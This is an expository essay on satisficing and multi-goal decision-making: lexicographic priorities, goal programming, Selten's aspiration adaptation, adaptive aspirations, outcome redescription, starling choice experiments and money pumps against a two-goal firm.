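Moldau also claims, more ambitiously, that anyone who satisfices must have several irreducible goals, meaning goals with no rate of exchange between them. Suppose a manager settles for one plan when another would make more profit. If profit were her only goal, she would prefer the other plan, so some other goal, such as revenue or saving effort, must count in favour of the one she chose. Moldau concludes that no real-valued function can represent her preferences.

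The first half of the argument is persuasive when a manager knows about the better plan and still declines it. It is less persuasive when Simon's house seller accepts $16,000 before anyone has offered $25,000, because his choice doesn't show that he prefers the lower price.

The second half doesn't follow, because a manager who stops searching to save effort may trade effort against profit at some rate, in which case one function covers both. Moldau treats goals with such a rate as parts of a single objective, but his proof doesn't rule out such a rate for the second goal. The function with a jump at 10 is also a counterexample, because it is real-valued and a firm that maximises it chooses (10, 10) over (15, 9), settling for less profit than it could have. Moldau's conclusion does hold for rankings in which the second goal breaks ties at every level of the first.

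### Priorities in planning methods

Planners have used ranked targets since the 1960s in a method called goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper proposed in 1961. The planner sets a target for each goal, and a computer looks for the plan that deviates least from these targets. In the version with priorities, the computer first minimises the deviation on the most important goal. Among the plans that tie on that goal, it then minimises the deviation on the next one, and so on.

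Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, describe goal programming as the usual way to put satisficing into practice. One of the two weaknesses they identify is that it can waste opportunities. In one of their examples, a planner wants to keep two quantities as low as possible and sets targets of 0 and 3. The method can return (1, 3) even though (1, 2) is available, because (1, 3) already meets the second target and the method doesn't count further improvement. The function with a jump has the same defect, since it gives (10, 10) and (14, 13) the same utility.

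The other weakness is instability, since very small changes in the data can lead to a completely different plan. For example, a firm that puts profit first would choose a plan with a profit of 10 and a share of 2 over one with a profit of 9.99 and a share of 10. If its accountants then revised the first plan's profit to 9.98, it would choose the second plan.

The waste is easier to fix than the instability. In *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, Ogryczak (2001) analyses models that keep improving outcomes after the targets have been met. In some of them, any improvement to a goal below its target is better than any improvement to a goal above its target. At (9, 12), a tenth of a point of profit is worth more than 5 points of share, and at (12, 9), a tenth of a point of share is worth more than 5 points of profit. Priority goes to whichever goal is below its target,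 which is closer to how Cyert and March described attention than a permanent order of goals is.

Users of these methods often change their targets after seeing a proposed plan. Ogryczak and Lahoda count this as an advantage, because people can use the methods without having consistent preferences. The program follows a fixed ranking within each run, but the ranking can change from one run to the next.

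### Small risks to the first goal

Few plans have certain results, so the firm usually has to choose between gambles, which makes priority rankings much more demanding. The standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it keeps that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Continuity requires that if an agent ranks three outcomes from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. An agent that satisfies all four conditions maximises the expected value of a single utility function.

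A firm with a strict priority violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the best outcome, written as (profit, share), is (10, 10), the middle one is (10, 1) and the worst is (9, 10), and the firm compares gambles first by expected profit, counted up to 10, and then by share. The middle outcome gives a profit of 10 for certain. If a mixture has any chance of the worst outcome, even one in a billion, its expected profit is below 10, so the firm chooses the middle outcome and gives up 9 points of share. If that chance is zero, the mixture is just the best outcome, and the firm prefers it. The firm is therefore never indifferent between the mixture and the middle outcome.

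In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what the other three conditions imply without continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states his theorem as follows: an agent satisfies those three conditions exactly when it compares gambles by a list of expected utilities, in lexicographic order. Such an agent still has fixed preferences and may have good reasons for them. Shakerinava and colleagues, who study these rankings for use in machine learning, give the example of a critical safety requirement that must come before everything else.

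The function with a jump doesn't capture this attitude to risk. It gives the three outcomes utilities of 20, 11 and 9, so a firm that maximised expected utility would give up (10, 1) for a gamble between (10, 10) and (9, 10) as long as the chance of missing the profit target was below 9/11, or about 82%. A larger jump reduces the risk the firm will accept. If utility is 1,000 plus share once profit reaches 10, the ranking of certain outcomes stays the same, but the firm accepts the gamble only if the chance of missing the target is below about 0.9%. A still larger jump lowers this limit further, but never to zero.

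In practice, a large jump in utility at the profit target may be enough. A firm that gave profit strict priority would hardly ever consider market share, because almost every decision slightly changes the risk to profit.

The firm could instead set a target for the risk. Suppose it maximises the chance of reaching a profit of 10 until that chance is 95%, and then maximises expected share. Plan P has a 94% chance and a share of 1, while plan Q has a 90% chance and a share of 10, so the firm prefers P. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the chosen plan goes ahead or the firm receives a profit of 10 and a share of 5 for certain. The chances become 97% with P and 95% with Q. Both meet the target, so the firm chooses Q for its higher expected share. If the toss then selects the plan, the firm would rather have P. The target lets share influence the choice, but the firm's preferences now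 violate independence, which a strict priority ranking satisfies.

### Targets and "close enough"

A firm may be reluctant to let a hundredth of a point of profit override a large difference in share, so it could adopt a rule of ignoring small differences in profit. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied such rules in 1969, and they can produce cycles.

Suppose an agent scores three options on two goals, giving A (1, 3), B (2, 2) and C (3, 1). If two options differ by more than 1.5 on the first goal, that goal decides between them. Otherwise the second goal does.

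- A and B differ by 1 on the first goal, so the second goal decides and A beats B.
- B and C also differ by 1, so B beats C.
- A and C differ by 2, so the first goal decides and C beats A.

No utility function, with or without jumps, can represent these choices, and neither can a list of utilities. Mandler's proof doesn't apply because the first criterion isn't transitive. A is close enough to B, and B to C, but A isn't close enough to C. Fishburn (1976) cites work by Tversky and others suggesting that cycles can arise from people's sense of what counts as a significant difference.

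A fixed target of 2 on the first goal avoids the cycle. B and C meet the target and A doesn't, so A comes last, and B beats C on the second goal, which gives the ranking B, C, A. The firm can tell whether an option meets the target without comparing it with another option, as it would have to do to tell whether the option is close enough.

To be consistent, the firm must set a target, and it will treat options just above and just below that target very differently. The ranking also depends on the target chosen. With a target of 1, all three options meet it and the ranking is A, B, C. With a target of 3, only C meets it and the ranking is C, B, A. Each ranking is free of cycles as long as the target stays fixed. But a firm that chooses A over B while its target is 1, then raises its target to 2, will choose B over C and C over A, which completes the same cycle that Tversky's rule produces.

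## The case that no stable utility function exists

A firm that ranks its goals by priority has stable preferences only while its targets stay the same. Some economists doubt that an agent's targets, or the goal it attends to, stay the same for long, and they think it is a mistake to look for one utility function behind its choices.

### Conflicts settled by switching

In *Satisficing*, a lecture from the 1970s, the economist Roy Radner accepted that people have goals and look for improvements. But he thought it might often be bad psychology to assume that they reconcile conflicting goals in a single transitive ranking. They may switch attention and effort from one goal to another, "with results that do not appear to be transitive".

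Such an agent can be consistent at any one moment. A firm that uses local evaluation has one transitive ranking of plans while it attends to profit and another while it attends to share. The cycle appears only when an observer combines choices from different months, as when the fixed-order firm with conflicting goals moves from (9, 7) to (10, 6) and back.

Radner suggested an analogy with groups whose members have conflicting interests. If a board's finance director decides one month and its sales director the next, the board's decisions could go round in the same circle even though each director knows exactly what she wants.

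Radner also noted that agents drop some goals and add others over time. If the firm starts to care about its carbon emissions, its position takes three numbers to describe, and a function that ranks pairs of numbers can no longer rank its options.

Radner pointed out that an agent can try to improve the way it searches, but it then needs a way to search for those improvements, and so on. He argued that at some level it is no longer useful to assume that the agent optimises. This is an objection to the view that switching may be the best policy for an agent when thinking takes time and effort.

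In simple problems, as with Simon's house seller, an aspiration level can be the best policy. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, describe a shopper looking for a television. Prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to another shop costs her 15. Her best policy is to buy as soon as she finds a price of 789 or less. However, Radner observed that in some fairly simple problems no aspiration level gives the best policy, even one that can change with what the agent has found so far. People also use aspiration levels in complicated problems, so the results for simple ones don't show that they are optimising when they do.

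### Selten's procedure

Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for his work on game theory, developed a theory of choice that has no utility function in it. He and Heinz Sauermann published it in German in 1962. Selten (1996), in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, gave a more formal version in English and called it a model of "non-optimizing" behaviour. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, explained it with an example that happens to use profit and market share. The procedure works like this:

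1. The decision-maker chooses several goal variables. She has no rate of exchange at which a gain on one makes up for a loss on another.
2. Each goal has a scale of possible aspiration levels. Together the scales form a grid, on which each point is a list of aspiration levels, such as 8 for profit and 7 for share.
3. She starts at one point, often the one she ended at last time, and finds out whether it is feasible. In a firm, top managers might ask their departments whether they can achieve it.
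4. If the point is feasible, she tries to raise one aspiration level by one step. An urgency order tells her which goal to try first, and this order can differ from one point to another. If the most urgent step isn't feasible, she tries the next most urgent one.
5. If the starting point isn't feasible, she lowers the aspiration level of one goal, called the retreat variable, until she reaches a feasible point. Then she tries to move up again.
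6. When she can't raise any aspiration level further, she stops and carries out the plan that goes with that point.

Suppose the firm can achieve any combination of profit and share that adds up to 16 or less. Profit is the more urgent goal until its aspiration level reaches 8, and then share becomes more urgent. Share is also the retreat variable.

| Starting aspirations (profit, share) | Steps | Final plan |
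|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | Raises profit to 8, then share to 8 | (8, 8) |
| (6, 9) | Raises profit to 7, then finds no further step feasible | (7, 9) |
| (11, 8) | Lowers share to 5, then finds no step up feasible | (11, 5) |

The firm has the same opportunities each time but ends with three different plans. A firm that maximised a fixed utility function would do this only if it were indifferent between the three plans. Selten's decision-maker never compares the final plans with each other.

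Adding an option slightly better than (8, 8) can test whether indifference is the explanation. Suppose a new distributor makes (8, 9) feasible. If the firm were indifferent between (8, 8) and (11, 5), and liked more share, it would prefer (8, 9) to (11, 5). But if it starts from (11, 8), it still lowers share step by step and stops at (11, 5).

The firm never discovers that (8, 9) is available, so we can't conclude that it prefers (11, 5). If someone showed it both plans, Selten's procedure would give it no way to compare them. Its preferences are incomplete, though not necessarily cyclic. One part of them stays fixed because, as Rosenfeld and Kraus note, more of any goal is better if the others stay the same.

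### Why Selten gave up utility

Selten's main objection to standard decision theory is that it requires people to have consistent preferences and probability judgements. He says that checking a set of such judgements for consistency is NP-complete. No known method is fast for every problem of this kind, and the work can grow extremely fast as the number of judgements increases. Selten concludes that people can't be the decision-makers the standard theory describes.

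This objection is strongest for probability judgements about logically connected events. A computer can quickly check even a long list of simple preferences, such as A over B and B over C, for cycles. An agent can also be consistent without checking anything, as a firm is when it always picks the most profitable plan. Selten's argument gives a reason to expect inconsistency from people who make many complicated judgements, but it doesn't prove that every agent with limited computing power lacks a utility representation.

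He also has a more practical reason. In one of his laboratory tasks, a participant runs a monopoly for fifty periods and earns more if total profit is higher. She knows which variables influence which others and where there are delays, but not the equations. She therefore chooses goals she can observe after each period, such as current profit, product quality and brand awareness, and tries to keep them all at satisfactory levels.

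This participant can't use total profit to decide whether to accept a little less quality for a little more brand awareness, because she doesn't know how either will affect it. One could still call total profit her stable utility function, but it describes what she hopes to achieve, and her choices may be far from the ones that would maximise it.

Selten wanted to do without probabilities too. A bank that fears a crisis could make the highest rate of loan defaults it can survive one of its goals. Raising the aspiration level for this goal makes the bank safer, and its managers only have to decide which default rates to prepare for, not how likely each one is. The conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on choices between gambles hardly apply here, because the managers never assign the probabilities that define a gamble.

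Laboratory tests have supported some of the theory's basic steps, but Rosenfeld and Kraus quote Selten as writing in 1998 that it was "a useful point of departure" and would probably need changes based on experiments.

### Targets that follow past results

In Selten's procedure, the firm's past affects its choices through its starting aspirations. Cyert and March gave a formula for how aspirations change over time. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, state it as

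*A<sub>t</sub>* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*C*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

Here *A<sub>t</sub>* is the aspiration level for period *t*, *P*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the firm's performance in the previous period, and *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the performance of comparable firms in that period. The weights *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub> lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Aspirations that follow such a formula are called adaptive aspirations.

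Changes in aspiration levels can reverse a preference. Suppose a firm keeps its share aspiration fixed at 10 but updates its profit aspiration to the average of the old level and its last profit result, ignoring other firms. It follows the fixed-order rule, with profit first. At the start of January, its position is (8, 9) and its profit aspiration is also 10. The firm can choose a project that adds a point of profit or one that adds a point of share. It chooses the profit project because its profit is below the aspiration level.

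Before the project begins, a recession cuts profit to 6 for January and February. The aspiration level for profit falls to (10 + 6)/2 = 8 after January and to (8 + 6)/2 = 7 after February. At the start of March, a large order brings profit back to 8. Share is still 9, and its aspiration level is still 10.

| Start of | Position | Profit aspiration | Preferred project |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | (8, 9) | 10 | One more point of profit |
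| February | (6, 9) | 8 | One more point of profit |
| March | (8, 9) | 7 | One more point of share |

In January the firm preferred (9, 9) to (8, 10). In March, at the same position and with the same two projects on offer, it preferred (8, 10) to (9, 9). No fixed function of the final position can represent both choices. One bad month would have been enough to reverse the preference, since the first one lowered the aspiration level to 8, which a profit of 8 meets.

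The same reversal happens if the firm checks both goals before it chooses. For example, when both aspiration levels are 10, the smallest-shortfall function gives (9, 9) a utility of −1 and (8, 10) a utility of −2. When the profit aspiration falls to 7, the utility of (9, 9) stays at −1, but that of (8, 10) rises to 0.

Other firms' results can also change the firm's preference. Suppose the firm gives a weight of one third to each term in the formula, and comparable firms earned 10 in both months. Its profit aspiration falls only to about 8.7 after the first month and 8.2 after the second. A profit of 8 is still too low in March, so the firm chooses profit again. If the other firms had earned 6, the aspiration would have fallen to about 6.4 and the firm would have chosen share.

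A lower target may reflect new information. When Simon's house seller lowers his price after poor offers, he has learned what he can expect to get, and a fixed utility function can explain his decision. This explanation works less well for the firm's two projects, because their results were certain in both January and March. The firm learned something from the recession about how much profit it could expect, but that alone gives it no reason to change its ranking of (9, 9) and (8, 10). The explanation would work if, for example, the recession had changed how useful a point of profit would be later.

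The weights in the formula may change too. Luo and Shinkle studied the sales targets of listed American companies from 2006 to 2016. In industries where conditions changed more, companies gave less weight to their old targets and more to recent results, both their own and those of comparable companies. In more complex environments, they gave more weight to their own results and less to their old targets and the results of comparable companies. So an observer who knew a company's past results might still not know its current aspiration level.

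Radner's lecture contains a different rule for a single goal, in which aspirations never fall. The agent searches for improvements until its performance reaches its aspiration level, and its performance at the end of the search becomes the next aspiration level. If the aspiration level is 10 and performance jumps from 9 to 11, the next aspiration level is 11.

### The goal attended to before

An agent's past can influence its choices even if its aspiration levels never change. Suppose two firms follow the until-met rule, have aspiration levels of 10 for both profit and market share, and can raise one goal only by lowering the other. Both firms are at (8, 8), with profit listed first. The first firm came from (10, 6), where it had met its profit target, so it is now working on share. It cuts prices and moves to (7, 9). The second came from (6, 10), where it had met its share target, so it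 is working on profit. It raises prices and moves to (9, 7).

The two firms have the same position, aspirations and options, but they make opposite choices. To predict their choices, an observer would have to know what each firm was doing before.

Under Radner's rule for a single goal, the agent's behavior similarly depends on past performance. After a search ends, the agent rests until performance has fallen by a set amount, then searches again. Suppose the last search ended at a profit of 10 and the next will begin when profit falls to 7. At a profit of 8, the agent is resting if profit has fallen from 10 but searching if it has risen from 7.

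This kind of memory doesn't necessarily conflict with a fixed utility function. A shop may let its stock run low before it orders more, because every delivery has a fixed charge. Similarly, an agent may put off a search because starting one takes effort. Its utility function then has to include that effort, and its best action depends on whether it has already started the search.

Switching costs are a less convincing explanation for the until-met firm whose goals conflict. They could explain why it continues to work on profit at (8, 8), but the firm keeps moving between (10, 6) and (6, 10) and incurs the cost at each end. A firm that maximised a fixed function of its position minus switching costs, and could stay where it was, would do better to find a good position and stay there.

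Radner also discussed a manager who "puts out fires" by always attending to the activity with the lowest performance. This is the worst-first rule with equal aspiration levels, except that when several activities tie for lowest, Radner's manager stays with the one she was already working on if it is among them. At (8, 8), her choice therefore depends on what she did before. This is still consistent with the smallest-shortfall function, which gives (9, 8) and (8, 9) the same utility, because an agent that is indifferent between two options can choose based on its past without contradicting itself.

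### Which descriptions fail

Moving aspirations, local evaluation and memory of the attended goal can occur separately, and they don't all cause the same problem.

If a firm's aspirations change, its preferences can reverse even if it checks every goal before accepting a plan. Such a reversal rules out both a fixed function of the final position and a priority ranking with fixed targets. But changing aspirations don't cause reversals if the firm uses them only to decide what to work on. For example, a firm that compared plans by the sum of profit and share would be indifferent between (9, 9) and (8, 10) in both January and March.

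Local evaluation can reverse preferences even when the aspirations stay fixed. For example, the fixed-order firm picks plan X (12, 8) over plan Y (8, 11) when it starts from (9, 7), but picks Y over X when it starts from (10, 9). A priority ranking with the same targets can't explain this reversal, because it always ranks X above Y. Making the current aspiration levels an input to the utility function doesn't help either, because they are the same for both choices. The function would also need the firm's starting position.

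If work has no side effects and the firm judges every plan by all its goals, its memory of the attended goal affects only the order of work. But when memory is combined with local evaluation, even a utility function that includes the starting position cannot represent the firm's choices, because the two until-met firms at (8, 8) start from the same place and choose differently.

| Cause of the reversals | Function of the final position | Function that also includes current aspirations | Function that also includes current aspirations and the starting position |
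|---|---|---|---|
| Moving aspirations, with all goals checked | Fails | Works | Works |
| Local evaluation under the fixed-order rule | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Local evaluation under the until-met rule | Fails | Fails | Fails |

For the until-met rule, the function would also need the goal the agent is attending to as an input. Defenders of utility can reply that aspirations and the attended goal belong in the description of an outcome. If so, one function can cover all three cases. Selten's decision-maker presents a different problem, because she has never compared (11, 5) with (8, 8). A richer description might help an observer predict which plan she will end up with, but it wouldn't show that she prefers it to the other.

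## Whether a richer description of outcomes settles the matter

Economists and biologists often add an agent's past or its current state to their descriptions of outcomes, sometimes with good results. But anyone who is free to add anything can explain any behaviour.

### Fixed tastes and a growing stock

People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it. It seems natural to say that their tastes have changed, but Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that we learn more by assuming that tastes stay the same. In their theory, people value the appreciation they get from music, not the hours they spend on it:

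*U* = *U*(*M*, *Z*), where *M* = *f*(*t*, *S*)

Here *M* is music appreciation, *Z* is everything else the person consumes, *t* is the time she spends listening, and *S* is her stock of "consumption capital", meaning her skill and experience as a listener. Past listening adds to *S*, and a larger *S* reduces the time she needs to produce a given amount of appreciation. She therefore consumes more appreciation as she gains experience, although *U* has not changed.

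Heroin has the opposite effect. Past euphoria reduces the stock, so the user needs more of the drug to get the same euphoria. If his demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost, he takes more heroin over time even as he gets less euphoria.

Nobody can observe consumption capital directly, so the theory would be worth little without predictions. Stigler and Becker made several, such as that a tax should reduce the use of beneficially addictive goods more than the use of harmfully addictive ones. They complained that explanations based on changing tastes have "endless degrees of freedom", while those based on prices and incomes must be consistent with the laws of demand.

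They also explained some habits as a way to save effort. Suppose a buyer needs one unit of a good each week, a search for the best price *p* costs her *C*, and the price she pays rises by a fraction δ each week after a search. The best number of purchases per search is roughly √(2*C*/(δ*p*)). If a search costs 8% of the price and δ is 1%, she should search once and then return to the same seller for the next three purchases. An observer would see her ignore other sellers for weeks and then compare them all. To predict this, he would need to know when she last searched. The date of that search belongs in the description because it affects how much she can gain from a new one.

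### Aspirations as part of the outcome

Models of habit formation apply the same idea to a moving reference level, with a person's satisfaction depending on how her consumption compares with a level that follows her past consumption. A firm with adaptive aspirations can be modeled the same way. The earlier function, which jumps at a profit of 10, can instead jump at the firm's current profit aspiration *a*, so that *u* equals profit when profit is below *a*, and *a* + share otherwise.

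This removes the reversal that followed the recession, when the firm's profit aspiration fell from 10 to 7.

| Month | Profit aspiration | *u* of (9, 9) | *u* of (8, 10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 9 | 8 | (9, 9) |
| March | 7 | 16 | 17 | (8, 10) |

The function is the same in both months, and only its input differs. But the function gives (9, 9) a utility of 9 in January and 16 in March, as if the firm were better off for expecting less. The firm's choices don't support this, because it never chose between aspiration levels. We could subtract 100 from both March utilities and the function would fit those choices just as well.

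It matters whether the firm really cares about its aspiration level, because its own results change that level. Suppose its utility each month is (profit − *a*) + (share − 10), and next month's *a* is the average of this month's *a* and this month's profit. An extra point of profit for one month adds 1 to utility now, but it raises *a* by a half next month, a quarter the month after, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra point is worth only

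1 − (0.45 + 0.45² + 0.45³ + …) ≈ 0.18.

A firm that looked ahead would refuse to give up half a point of share for one month in return for that point of profit, while a firm that looked only at its current aspiration would accept. So even after we include aspirations in the description of outcomes, we still have to find out whether the firm takes its future aspirations into account.

### A utility function for any behaviour

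If outcomes may include complete histories, every agent has a utility function. Shah (2018) made this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, as part of a debate about whether advanced AI systems would pursue goals. The function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. The agent therefore maximises this function however it behaves. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the example of a creature that merely twitches.

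The fixed-order firm with conflicting goals moves back and forth between (9, 7) and (10, 6). It maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it raises prices at (9, 7) and cuts them at (10, 6). A firm that raised prices on even dates and cut them on odd dates would maximise another function of the same kind. To write down either function, we must already know what the firm will do in every situation, so we can't learn anything new about the firm's behaviour from the function.

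This result doesn't count against Stigler and Becker, because the stock in their model follows a stated rule and leads to predictions that could be wrong. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but asks when modelling something as a utility maximiser is a good idea, rather than whether it is possible.

### Which differences may count

An observer who refuses all redescription and looks only at the choices still faces the problem. The economist Amartya Sen showed why in 1993 with an example that Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss in detail in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* A guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when offered only the small and middle-sized slices, she takes the small one. This violates a standard consistency condition, which requires that if she picks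 the middle-sized slice from three, she still picks it when the largest is gone. A polite guest who always leaves the largest slice for someone else would make exactly these choices.

In the other example, a person accepts an invitation to tea but stays at home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something about the host from the longer list of options.

Sen argued that judging whether a person's choices are rational requires knowing what the person is trying to do, as well as whether the choices meet formal conditions. Likewise, the firm's choices in January and March are consistent if its managers want to do at least as well as the firm usually does, but inconsistent if they care only about the levels of profit and share and value them the same way in both months.

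Sen's polite guest becomes consistent if we describe the slices as "largest" and "next to largest". Baccelli and Mongin object that this is trivial. Under the new description, the two sets of options no longer overlap in the way the consistency condition requires, so no choice could violate it. Similarly, if every outcome of the firm's projects included the date, its January choice could never conflict with its March choice. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero" when redescriptions distinguish winning nothing with regret from winning nothing without it.

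The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If managers receive a bonus when profit reaches the aspiration level, a profit of 9 brings a bonus when the level is 7 but not when it is 10, so the description of the outcome may include the aspiration level. It may not include the date if nothing else depends on it. It probably may not include the attended goal either, since plan X brings the same profit and the same share whichever goal the firm was working on when it accepted the plan.

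Baccelli and Mongin find Broome's rule ambiguous. "Rational" might mean only that the agent's preferences are consistent with one another, or that there are good reasons for them. On the first reading, it is enough that politeness would make sense of the guest's choices, while on the second, politeness must also have been appropriate. The philosopher James Dreier objected that a reason that would justify a choice may not be the agent's own reason. For example, the firm's managers might have a bonus scheme but ignore it.

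Baccelli and Mongin think the best rule of this kind, if we have to use one, is to count outcomes as different when the agent actually prefers one to the other. We could ask the agent how they distinguish outcomes, but people can't always say.

A redescription should also cover every outcome it applies to. Baccelli and Mongin illustrate this with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles that many people find reasonable but that conflict with expected-utility theory. A common defence of the theory adds regret to one outcome, winning nothing after turning down a sure prize. But someone who took the sure prize might also regret missing a larger one. When Baccelli and Mongin applied full theories of regret, they could reproduce the paradoxical choices or keep the axiom, but not both. Likewise, if aspirations explain the firm's reversal, they should also affect its other choices between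 profit and share.

In reply to Baccelli and Mongin, Schwarz says he would keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. The constraints would then have to rule out arbitrary explanations.

### Hungry starlings

A diner may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. She isn't irrational, because her state changes between choices. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give this example and ask whether changes of state could also explain the finding that adding a poor third option, called a decoy, can change how animals choose between two better ones.

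Schuck-Paim and colleagues trained wild-caught European starlings to peck coloured keys for food. One key gave 5 units of food after 10 seconds and another gave 2 units after 4 seconds, so both gave half a unit per second of waiting. The birds encountered two decoys in separate treatments. One gave 5 units after 20 seconds, and the other gave 1 unit after 4 seconds. Because a 60-second pause followed every trial, a decoy's delay mattered less than the amount of food it gave, and birds got more food overall in the treatment with the 5-unit decoy.

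Three experiments separated the effect of the decoys from the effect of the food.

| Experiment | Birds | Food intake in the two treatments | Preference for the larger, later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, free food in the amounts the decoys would have supplied | 10 | Different | Stronger when intake was lower (*p* < 0.008) |
| Decoys, no correction for intake | 6 | Different | Seemed stronger when intake was lower (*p* = 0.06) |
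| Decoys, extra food to equalise intake | 6 | Equal | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.68) |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments had the same effect. Schuck-Paim and colleagues also compared choices between two keys with choices among three. They found significant inconsistencies only in the birds whose intake they had not equalised, and only when they compared trials from different treatments. Within a treatment, whether the decoy was present at the moment of choice made no detectable difference.

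They suggest that extra food is worth more to a hungrier bird. The smaller, quicker reward brings less food per minute once the pauses are included, so choosing it is a worse mistake for a hungrier bird.

The groups were small, and failing to find a difference among six birds is weak evidence that none exists. The experiment without decoys is more convincing, because changing the birds' food intake was enough to change their preference. The researchers had also chosen this detail, energy state, in advance and could change it independently of the options, so it wasn't merely a label for whatever the birds did.

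Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that energy state explains every inconsistency in animals. *Irrational choice and the value of information* attributes a different inconsistency in starlings to a mismatch between their psychology, which is adapted to a world where information affects what they do next, and an experiment that gave them information they couldn't use. The paper also rejects Selten's view that theorists can do without utilities. It argues that natural selection does the optimising and the bird doesn't have to.

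### A test for useful descriptions

The starling experiments suggest how to test a utility function for the firm. We fix the description of outcomes before looking at the choices we want to explain. For example, we might include only profit, share, the profit aspiration and the formula by which the aspiration moves.

Next, we estimate the function from some choices and use it to predict others. In *Choosing fast and simply*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020) did something similar with starlings, measuring how quickly the birds responded to each option on its own. These response times accurately predicted which option the birds preferred when given a choice. For the firm, we could tell some managers that comparable firms had done well and tell others that those firms had done badly. If good news raises aspirations and bad news lowers them, the managers who heard good news should be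 more likely to choose the profit project. We can't predict this from a function over complete histories until we know what the managers will do.

A very flexible utility function may still fit behaviour too easily. To allow for this, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose calling a rule of behaviour goal-directed if it is much more likely to arise from near-optimal pursuit of a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing a rule at random. In their tests in small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, agents following rules that scored as more goal-directed tended to stay put less often and to keep more states within reach.

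Xu and Rivera also use reward functions that give rewards in only a few situations, which makes it harder to reward an agent for each thing it happens to do. The score depends on which reward functions we treat as likely, so we still have to judge which goals are plausible.

Finally, we check whether the firm's gains around closed loops sum to zero. If the description includes aspirations, a loop is closed only when the aspirations also return to their starting levels. Suppose the firm uses the smallest-shortfall function and swaps (9, 9) for (8, 10) when its profit aspiration is 7. The aspiration then rises to 10, the firm swaps back, and the aspiration falls to 7 again.

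| Step | *u* before | *u* after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps (9, 9) for (8, 10) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Aspiration rises from 7 to 10 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Swaps (8, 10) for (9, 9) | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Aspiration falls from 10 to 7 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The changes sum to zero only if the firm counts the rise in its aspiration as a loss of 2. Such a firm should be willing to give something up to prevent the rise, perhaps by holding back good results so that next year's target stays low. A firm that counts only its swaps gains 2 each time it completes the cycle, so a function of position and aspirations doesn't describe how it values those swaps.

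Local evaluation under the fixed-order rule fails the test even when aspirations stay fixed, as the earlier loop from (10, 9) showed. Adding the attended goal to the description of each position doesn't help, because under this rule the position already determines which goal the firm attends to. A function that also includes the firm's previous position can fit the choices, but it assigns values to moves, and the firm can make a series of valuable moves without reaching a better position.

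## When a series of trades can drain such an agent

A firm that sees a gain in every move, even when its moves bring it back to where it started, may lose money to a trader who charges for each one. Philosophers mostly use such money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational, but a firm also has a practical reason to worry about them.

According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship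 for the same reason. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can lead him from full professor to assistant, then to associate, then back to full professor. The candidate then has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

Gustafsson isn't sure that Davidson and his colleagues meant this as a story about exploitation. They may only have wanted to show that the candidate would regret any choice he made. The term "money pump" came ten years later.

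### A pump for the two-goal firm

Suppose the firm aspires to a level of 10 for both profit and market share, uses local evaluation, and currently has a profit of 10 and a market share of 9. A rival offers to sell it a block of customers, and later offers to buy back a larger block for the same price.

| Trade | Position before | Goal attended to | Firm gives | Firm gets | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
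| 1 | (10, 9) | Share | 3 profit | 1 share | (7, 10) |
| 2 | (7, 10) | Profit | 2 share | 3 profit | (10, 8) |

The firm accepts both trades under the fixed-order, worst-first and until-met rules, because only one goal is short at each trade. It ends with the same profit and one point less market share, which the rival has gained without giving anything in return.

The rival can then sell the firm 2 points of share for 3 points of profit, leaving the firm at (7, 10), and buy back 3 points of share for the same price, leaving it at (10, 7). After nine such rounds, the firm has no market share left.

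Local evaluation can also be ruinous in a single trade. At (10, 9), the firm would accept a move to (0, 9.1). Someone who cared enough about share could defend that trade, because share rises. The two trades in the table, however, leave the firm lower on one goal and higher on neither, so it is worse off by any standard that counts both goals.

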